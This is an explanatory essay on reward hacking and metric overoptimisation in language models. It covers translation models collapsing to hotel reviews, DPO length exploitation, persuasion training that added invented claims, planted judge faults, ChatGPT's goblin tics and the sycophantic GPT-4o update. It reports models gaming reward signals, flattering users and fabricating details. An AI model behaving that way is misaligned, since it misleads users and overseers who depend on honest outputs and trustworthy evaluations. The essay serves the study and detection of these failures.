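Tuning against BLEURT can produce a hotel review only if the model already has some chance of writing one. The training corpus contained many near-identical reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the model could easily produce their phrases even when the source had nothing to do with hotels. BLEURT must also overrate those phrases. Yan and colleagues suggest that it does so because its training data came partly from the same translation corpora, with many synthetic examples added.

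From there the training rule can do the rest. If a candidate contains a hotel phrase and scores slightly above the others, the update makes the phrase more likely, and more of the next candidates contain it. Some of those contain two such phrases and score higher still. Learning to translate one sentence well helps mainly with similar sentences, whereas a text that scores well against any reference earns a high reward whatever the source. The updates from unrelated sentences then all push the model towards the same text. (Yan and colleagues document the hotel reviews in the corpus and the final collapse. The steps in between are an inference from the training rule.)

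The BLEURT score kept rising for 5,750 steps. A run tuned on COMET with the same languages peaked after 550 steps and did not collapse. Tuning on BLEURT worked well for translation into English, where it also raised the scores from COMET and another learned metric, UniTE. So a successful run in one language direction is weak evidence that a run in another will succeed.

Tuning against BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, led to a different universal translation. For many sentences, the German-to-English model output "Mallorca!" repeatedly. Repetition is easy to predict, so metrics based on probability tend to score it too highly. Another version of BARTScore measured the probability of the reference given the translation. Tuning against that version led to universal suffixes, which the model could add after a correct translation without lowering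 the score.

Yan and colleagues tested two remedies on the English-to-German model. The first was to train it partly on the metric and partly to imitate human text, as Paulus and colleagues had done. With 40% or 60% of the weight on BLEURT, the learned metrics rose and the word-matching metrics held steady. The second was to combine BLEURT with either BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, or COMET. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised both COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%.

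Both combinations also stopped the repetition. Yan and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when the outputs are more varied. It was 6.58 for the collapsed model and 11.55 for both combinations and the human references. The highest possible value for 3,003 sentences is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55, which a model reaches only if no two outputs are the same. Entropy doesn't measure whether the outputs are good. Yan and colleagues judged the repaired models only with automatic metrics, and they acknowledge that their approach can't find a defect that all the metrics share.

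### Why length is easy to exploit

Length is harder to judge than a hotel review given in place of a translation, because a longer answer is often better, up to a point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied length in models trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. As training moved the models further from the original, GPT-4's preference for their summaries over human-written ones rose and then fell. Under the looser limits on KL divergence, the models were at their best after only a quarter of the training data.

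DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. But the tuned model implies a score for every answer,

implied score = β log(P(answer) after tuning / P(answer) before tuning),

where β is a constant that controls how closely training holds the model to the original. DPO raises the implied score of the answers people preferred relative to the ones they rejected. If people chose the longer summary more often than not, making all long answers more likely fits a large share of those choices at once. It also requires very little ability, since a model can write more without understanding the post any better. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the answers of DPO-trained models kept getting longer after their win rate had stopped improving.

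Rafailov and colleagues tested how much the models relied on length by trying to predict the implied scores from length alone. The prediction worked best for the smallest model. It also worked better when training kept the models close to the original, although developers usually add that restriction to prevent overtuning. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change during training, relies more on the simplest features in its training data.

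Rafailov and colleagues then added a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training objective. The corrected model won more often when the comparison accounted for length. It did worse than the standard version when both stayed close to the original model, and its win rate still rose and then fell. The researchers say the correction may even have made overtuning worse.

One reason is that a model can exploit features other than length. A deeper problem is that the preference data leave most possible answers unrated. Suppose that one rater preferred answer A to answer B, another preferred B to A, and nobody rated C. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the tuned model also writes them equally often. A model that writes each half the time meets this condition, but so does one that writes A 1% of the time, B 1% of the time and C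 the other 98%. Nothing in the data penalises C, however bad it is, and a correction for length penalises it only if it is too long. In a toy version of the problem with a single preference pair, all three training methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

### Winning over an audience

In some experiments, the metric is a simulation of the people the text is meant to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained the open models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each of whom read two versions and chose a product to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that most of the audience chose. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

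The paper's headline figures for sales and elections combine results from different models and training methods. The table therefore includes only models trained with text feedback, and lists each model's gain beside the change in its output. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, in percentage points above 50. The last two columns give the share of texts in which GPT-4o found the problem.

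| Task | Model | Gain | Problem | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

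The 188.6% increase in disinformation reported in the abstract is for Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The share fell for Llama. Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. These increases occurred even though the prompts told the models to stay faithful to their sources.

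In sales pitches for a watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material. The version trained only on the audience's choices promised "high-quality materials", and the version with text feedback said the case was silicone, although the product description didn't say so. In a post about a bombing, the text-feedback model raised the death toll from 78 to 80. "Disinformation" here means only numbers and quantitative claims that were missing from the source, because GPT-4o checked for nothing else.

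El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to 38 people, who chose the trained model's version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%. The higher score carried over to human readers, though the statistical test overstates the certainty somewhat because it treats the 925 choices as independent. But a shopper can't tell from a pitch that the manufacturer never mentioned silicone, so asking people which text they prefer would not have revealed this artifact and might have counted it as an improvement.

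The evidence that training a model to win an audience makes it dishonest is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When El and Zou described the audience by age, education and income instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They also compared the trained models only with untrained ones, not with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches, so their results cannot separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of retraining a model on its own writing.

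### AI judges with a planted fault

It's usually hard to prove that a model has exploited an AI judge, because nobody knows all the judge's errors. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding an error themselves. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reward

reward = judge's score + 0.5 × bonus,

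where the bonus was 1 if the answer contained a chosen feature and 0 if it didn't. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format. They tried each on a set of instruction-following tasks and on health questions.

In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the judge's own score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on other benchmarks. On the health benchmark, training without a planted fault raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The models that learned to add the chosen words or the blessings improved less, to 44.4 and 43.2, and the model that learned to praise its own answers fell to 36.1.

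Their scores on WritingBench, a benchmark for general writing, also fell from the original model's 4.5. After training on the instruction tasks, the score was 4.4 with the sound judge and 3.9 to 4.0 with the faulty ones. After training on the health questions, it was 4.1 with the sound judge and 3.3 for the self-praising model, so specialising in health caused only part of that model's loss.

The models exploited some faults much sooner than others. On the instruction tasks, they began exploiting the chosen words around step 116, the format around step 301, and self-praise around step 478. Early in training, the chosen words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, so training for quality was already making them more common. Self-praise was more common in bad answers. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across the six runs, though that is a small sample.

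The model did not learn to add blessings on the instruction tasks or to use the fixed format on the health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced these features too rarely in those settings for training to reinforce them. The judge still had the faults, and the model might have learned to exploit them in a longer run.

### Better grading and what it leaves out

Wang and colleagues deliberately made a judge worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead compared a weak grader with a strong one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer open-ended medical and science questions, each with its own written rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the results against the same rubrics. Before training,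 GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. At each check, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

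The most common grading error, at 33% of cases, was giving full credit to an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Another 21% involved answers that were on topic but didn't make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both models.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric into the model's prompt, sampled some answers, and calculated how likely the model was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to do what the rubric describes without being prompted. Its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score. The training score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

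Even with the strong grader, judges disagreed about whether the answers were better. Those with the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who rated the answers as a whole, without a rubric, preferred the original. The trained model's answers were longer, made more claims and were more complete, but the judges without a rubric found them less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics carried a positive weight, and most of the gains came from criteria that reward including something. A model can earn points under such a rubric by adding content, and may lose nothing if the addition is false or irrelevant. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis with correlational support.

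Without a human comparison of the answers, it's hard to say which set of judges was right. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so its rising score doesn't resolve the objection. The safest conclusion is that better grading prevented one kind of overtuning but not another, which the rubric didn't cover.

### Runs that kept improving

The best evidence of lasting improvement in creative writing is still Motwani and colleagues' long training run, in which the rubric kept growing, so a habit that earned points early could lose its advantage later. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly varies the rubric during training by leaving out a random part at every step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

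*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) also improved the judge before training against it. It refined the judge's prompt through a contest between a model that generated text and a model that detected faults, then used the judge's pass-or-fail verdict as the reward. The trained model reached excellence rates between 92.4% and 96.6% on three evaluations and generally did better than one trained with a conventional reward model. These results come from the end of training, so they don't show whether an earlier version was better.

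In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), GPT-4.1 revised short pieces of creative writing over 50 rounds, using its own scores as feedback, with no change to its weights. The final versions did better on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic evaluation that corrects for length, than those from other methods, including the best of 50 separate attempts. It's encouraging that this advantage showed up on a different evaluation, but all the methods tuned text against a score. The comparison was between methods, so it doesn't show whether the 50th draft was better than the tenth.

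These experiments differ in too many ways to identify a single cause of success. But in the two cases with the clearest record over time, the developers either kept changing the rubric or used a much more accurate grader.

### Sorting the artifacts

The features that made text worse in these experiments fall into five groups, which differ in what a reviewer needs in order to notice them.

| Artifact | Examples | How to spot it |
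| --- | --- | --- |
| Padding | Fragments at the end of a summary; extra claims in a medical answer | Delete it and see whether the text loses anything |
| Stock phrases | "Galactic"; replies that open with "Okay"; blessings | Compare many texts |
| Confident tone | Self-praise; an invented material or death toll | Check the claims against the source |
| Decorative but empty language | "High-quality materials" | Ask what the phrase tells the reader |
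| Collapse to one output | The hotel review; "Mallorca!" | Compare outputs for unrelated prompts |

Padding is likely when a metric adds points for content and deducts little for excess. Removing the padding doesn't always restore quality, as the length correction showed, because the model may have learned other faults.

The creature words in ChatGPT's replies, covered in the next section, are stock phrases. A stock phrase that keeps spreading can end in collapse, which is the easiest artifact for a program to detect because it only has to count repeated outputs. But counting exact repeats would miss 512 different stories that all contain "galactic", so the program also has to look for shared words and openings.

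Confident tone and decorative language are harder to detect automatically, since AI judges may also score them highly, and some even favour literary nonsense. A careful reader can recognise "high-quality materials" as empty without more information. But the silicone watch case reads like an ordinary, useful detail, and only someone with the original product description would know that the model had made it up.

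## Two ChatGPT cases traced to reward signals

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI published accounts of two bad habits, mentioning goblins and flattery, that ChatGPT had learned from its training rewards. The flattery became serious enough that the company withdrew an update within days. Wang and colleagues knew what their judges would overrate because they had planted the faults themselves, whereas OpenAI had to start from the text and work out which of several rewards was responsible.

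### The creature words

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company responded by checking the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin", and asked colleagues to add both words to the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was very alarmed. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the first figure could mean a rise from one reply in a million to almost three.

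The creatures appeared in metaphors, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", an example in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). A reader may well enjoy one such metaphor, but they become an artifact through repetition, like the replies that open with "Okay".

The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI sorted the mentions by the personality each user had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a response from the other personalities. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% in Nerdy, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in the default personality, and fell in Efficient and Professional.

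The system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, partly explained the habit. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. But the habit seemed to grow from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word.

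Holding the task constant matters because some tasks, such as writing fantasy stories, are more likely to produce the word "goblin". If those tasks happened to receive high scores, a comparison across all tasks would associate "goblin" with high scores even if the word itself did not raise them.

The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the writing around it. An answer that mentions a goblin may also be funnier, and the reward may have favoured the humour. OpenAI could have tested this by removing only the creature from an answer and scoring the answer again, but it doesn't report doing so. Training would have made the word more common either way, as it did with the chosen words in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

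The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the creature answers scored. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with creature answers scoring higher in 16. If the datasets were independent and either kind of answer was equally likely to score higher in each, creature answers would score higher in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to occur by chance.

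### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the creatures also appeared without it. To see whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned them over the course of training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of replies with the prompt, they might rise from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. Such transfer is possible because the model uses the same weights under every prompt.

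OpenAI is right to say only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. It doesn't report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so something else in training could have raised both rates. The changes between releases were also much less even than those measured during training, at 3,881% for Nerdy and 64% for the default style. The release figures compare two finished models in use, so they needn't match the training measurement, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

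Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced this sort of spread in two small open models. They trained the models on answers that always included "goblin", with one system prompt per run, and then counted goblins under other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it mostly stayed confined to the prompt used in training. Across four habits, including flattery, the spread was usually wider when the training prompt produced internal activity close to the model's default. The correlation between distance from the default and how narrowly the habit stayed confined was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

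Earlier training could make the habit spread more to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues first used generic web text to train a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default, then taught it the goblin habit under that prompt. The rate of goblin mentions under the playful prompt was 51.3 percentage points above the average under other prompts, compared with 61.9 without the first stage. The habit still appeared mostly under the playful prompt.

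These models learned the goblin habit by imitating examples, without a reward, and they are tiny beside ChatGPT. The experiments make OpenAI's explanation plausible without showing that it is right. They also fit the later part of that explanation best, because OpenAI thinks the model's own answers became examples for it to imitate. The process has five steps:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
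2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts.
5. The model uses the word more readily, and more of its next answers contain it.

Small preferences can add up over such a loop. Suppose 2% of a model's answers mention a creature, developers are 1.5 times as likely to keep an answer for training if it mentions one, and the next model mentions creatures as often as its training examples do. The share rises to 3% after one round, 13% after five and 54% after ten. These numbers are invented, and real developers mix in other data, but the example shows how a word can become a habit even if it gives an answer only a modest advantage.

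Once the examples are in the dataset, supervised fine-tuning can teach the next model to talk about goblins even if the developer has removed the original reward.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI searched that model's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

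Employees noticed the mentions of creatures as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo reported that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. Wired made the instruction public a day before OpenAI published its explanation.

PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid solution". That is accurate for GPT-5.5, because the instruction does not change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who like goblins. Changing the reward and the data was a more thorough repair, but it could help only models trained afterwards. OpenAI published its account too early to include figures for those models.

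### Counting words across releases

Word counts are a cheap way to notice this kind of artifact, but a raw count can mislead. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend reporting two rates for each suspicious word or phrase:

incidence = replies containing the phrase / all replies

unwarranted incidence = replies in which the phrase is out of place / all replies

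A program can calculate the first, but people have to read the replies to determine the second, because a reply to a question about pond life should mention frogs. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The overall rate of goblin mentions can also change when the model has not. ChatGPT's rate is an average over its personalities, weighted by how often people use each one. The Nerdy personality accounted for two thirds of the mentions. If its users had all switched to the other styles and seen goblins at the average rate for those styles, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% even though the model's weights stayed the same. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI retired Nerdy, but that drop is not evidence that anyone had made the model itself less likely to mention goblins.

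Developers can avoid this problem by giving every release the same prompts, provided the prompts can elicit the habit. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, Bowman describes spending about an hour trying to provoke it. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times he asked it to name, in one word, a creature beginning with G. It also didn't mention goblins in any of ten answers to an open question about fantasy and adventure. Bowman took these results as evidence against a training artifact, but OpenAI's account now suggests that it was one. The tests probably missed the habit because they asked about creatures, whereas the model used creatures as metaphors for other things. A better test would have asked for ordinary help with software or cooking.

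Tracking a word's frequency also requires someone to think of checking that word. OpenAI checked for "goblin" because one researcher had happened to notice a few mentions of goblins. A developer could instead compare the frequency of every word between releases, but among tens of thousands of words some will rise by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore advise looking for candidates in one sample and testing them in another. They also advise reporting the length of replies, since longer replies have more room for any phrase. Finally, they advise recording the exact model version and time. The model's name alone may not identify the version. In September 2026, for example, Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model three days after launch without changing the name developers use to call it.

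### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please people at the expense of honest judgement is usually called sycophancy, and it can't be measured by counting a single word. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it.

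The update combined several changes, including to memory and data freshness. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

A simple sum illustrates how an added reward can outvote an existing one. Suppose that training maximises

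total reward = w₁ × primary reward + w₂ × thumbs reward,

and that the primary reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.5. With equal weights of 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.25. Neither reward scores either reply differently in the two cases. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, or said what the primary reward measures.

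Thumbs-down ratings are useful because they usually mean that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because the person who clicks it also wrote the prompt and may be pleased to hear that they are right. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks, and that this model proved too easy to over-optimise. OpenAI doesn't confirm either point, but its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

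### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI evaluated the update before launch with fixed test sets covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with other users'. The people who tried it seemed to like it.

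These A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. They were weak evidence on sycophancy because training had already used such clicks as a reward, so a model that had learned to earn approval could be expected to do well. This is a case of metric interference, even though the clicks came from real people.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Training had overridden the reward that restrained sycophancy, and some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

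Accounts differ on how clearly those people warned OpenAI. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. But according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone had found the candidate too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In the syndicated version, Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that the A/B test showed users preferred this candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. If the New York Times is right, OpenAI had been told before launch that the model was too sycophantic, but gave more weight to the A/B result.

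OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see problems with the model's behaviour. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version dated from March and, according to The Decoder, also had problems with sycophancy.

### What OpenAI changed and what others have measured

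OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the approval process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could comment before launch, and release notes that explain known limitations. OpenAI also said it would revise how it uses feedback in training so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

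A year later the creature words still took months to trace, and the source was again a reward that OpenAI had added to shape the model's personality. The delay doesn't show that the new process failed, because staff looked into users' complaints after GPT-5.1, found the words and judged them minor, which was reasonable given what they knew. A search for "goblin" can find that habit in millions of replies, but a reader can recognise sycophancy only by knowing whether the user's plan deserved the praise. An ordinary supportive sentence can be harmful if it encourages someone to stop taking medicine.

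Outsiders can confirm only parts of either account. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, plotted how often successive GPT models used creature words in its own traffic. In a statement quoted by Bowman, Arena confirmed the increase and noted that it had not instructed the models to avoid creatures. But only OpenAI holds the records behind the 76.2% figure, the transfer test, the search of the fine-tuning data and the claim that the thumbs reward weakened the primary one.

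Cheng and colleagues (2026), in a *Science* paper that Wu and colleagues review, provide better independent evidence that approval can reward sycophancy. They found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants still preferred and trusted the assistants that gave this advice, so an A/B test based on preference would have favoured the more harmful assistant.

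Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), also covered in that review, trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models, and they affirmed more false beliefs. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. OpenAI also found that a worse model could have good test results, but these researchers trained directly for warmth instead of using clicks.

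None of this measures whether OpenAI's repair worked. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, raised that question soon after the rollback in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*. He points out that OpenAI hadn't run the right tests before the release and asks what they would have shown. Wu and colleagues searched for evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. The most specific figures in their review come from an automated audit that Anthropic, a competitor, designed and ran itself. Claude Opus 5.5 received an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, against 1.77 for Opus 5.

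## Why checking with a second metric can fail

OpenAI's A/B tests on the GPT-4o update measured much the same approval that training had rewarded. The usual safeguard against this mistake is to tune a system on one metric and evaluate it on another, but the second metric may share the first one's errors. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) selected translations with COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. In all four of their test settings, the COMET and BLEURT scores rose while the average human rating fell.

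### Shared errors

The earlier formula for regression to the mean extends to a developer who tunes on one metric and checks with another that has an error of its own. Under the same assumptions about both errors,

gain in checking score = gain in tuned score × (Var(quality) + Cov(errors)) / (Var(quality) + Var(tuned metric's error)).

Cov(errors), the covariance of the two metrics' errors, is positive when the metrics tend to overrate the same texts. The true gain in quality follows the same formula without that term, so the check is accurate on average only if the covariance is zero. In the earlier example, where the variances were equal, a 3-point gain in the tuned score meant a 1.5-point gain in quality. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the checking score rises by 2.25 points, 50% more than the true gain.

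Learned translation metrics are likely to share errors because their training is similar. COMET and BLEURT are built on different language models, but both models learned from text in many languages and were then trained to predict people's ratings of translations. If those ratings include few examples of a certain fault, neither metric is likely to learn to penalise it. BLEU didn't reward hotel reviews as BLEURT did, so it exposed that collapse at once, but an error that slightly raises the score on every learned metric is much harder to catch.

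### Direct and indirect interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied this problem in machine translation and called it metric interference, or MINT. They call interference direct when a metric is used to choose among a system's outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when the metric has influenced the model's weights, either through the selection of training data or as a reward. They expected direct interference to distort evaluation more.

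A test of the indirect form used copies of Gemma, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One copy was trained on a random sample, and each of the others was trained on the examples that one metric had scored highest. The metrics were CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, all in versions that need no reference translation. Any two of the metrics' selections had at most about 3% of their combined examples in common.

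These are the results for English to Chinese. A lower MetricX score is better.

| Training data | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 |
| Chosen by CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.16 |
| Chosen by xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 24.16 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 23.07 |

On each learned metric, the model trained on that metric's own selection scored best. The reference-based versions of xCOMET and MetricX favoured the same models as their related metrics did, so switching to a related metric would not have removed the bias. All three selections beat the random sample on every score in the table, including BLEU. Filtering therefore probably helped, but we can't tell from these scores which filter was best.

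The other language directions fit this pattern less well. For English to German, German to English and Chinese to English, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection had the best score on almost every metric, including xCOMET. For German to English, the model trained on MetricX's selection had a worse MetricX score than the model trained on random data. Selecting data with a metric can therefore bias that metric's later scores, but it doesn't reliably do so.

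### Choosing translations with the metric

Pombal and colleagues studied direct interference using a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, a language model specialised in translation. It wrote 20 candidate translations of each source text, and MBR decoding chose one using COMET, BLEURT, BLEU or chrF, which is like BLEU but counts shared character sequences. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next piece of text.

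| Method, English to Chinese | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

MBR with COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point. A published rule of thumb for ordinary systems implies that people would prefer a system with such a lead more than 90% of the time, though Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure is probably too high for a system tuned on COMET. A developer who checked the result with CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX would have seen an improvement, but one who used BLEURT would have seen a slight decline, and one who used chrF or BLEU a large one. In the three other language directions BLEURT improved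 too, so all the learned metrics showed an improvement and the overlap metrics did not.

A developer might try to avoid this by choosing a checking metric that correlates weakly with the tuned one, but the correlations in the same paper suggest that this wouldn't work. When Pombal and colleagues compared metrics on translations of the same English source, COMET's scores correlated more strongly with chrF (0.67) than with CometKiwi (0.56). Yet MBR with COMET raised CometKiwi scores and lowered chrF scores. Two metrics can correlate because both are right or because they make the same mistakes, and an ordinary correlation doesn't distinguish between these causes.

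AI judges had the same problem. Pombal and colleagues ran MBR on Chinese-to-English translation with Prometheus 2, an open model built for grading text. The Prometheus score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, and the score from InstructScore, another AI judge, improved slightly, from −6.07 to −5.99. But COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. When InstructScore was used to choose the translations instead, the Prometheus score rose to 3.66 and COMET fell to 81.00. A developer who used either judge to check the other would have found that the two agreed.

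### Where the disagreement sits

An average can fall because every translation got slightly worse or because a few got much worse. Suppose that in 67 of 100 translations both COMET and chrF rise by 1 point, and in the other 33 COMET rises by 2 points while chrF falls by 12. On average, COMET rises by 1.3 points and chrF falls by 3.3, close to the changes in the experiment. These averages don't show that the metrics agreed on two thirds of the translations, or which translations a person should read.

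Pombal and colleagues therefore compared scores one translation at a time. Their reference point was the change from the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2 to the 70-billion-parameter version, both with greedy decoding, where COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. Switching the smaller model from greedy decoding to MBR with COMET lowered that share only to about 63%, but the disagreements became one-sided. COMET rose and chrF fell in roughly 33% of translations, and all other outcomes made up only about 4%.

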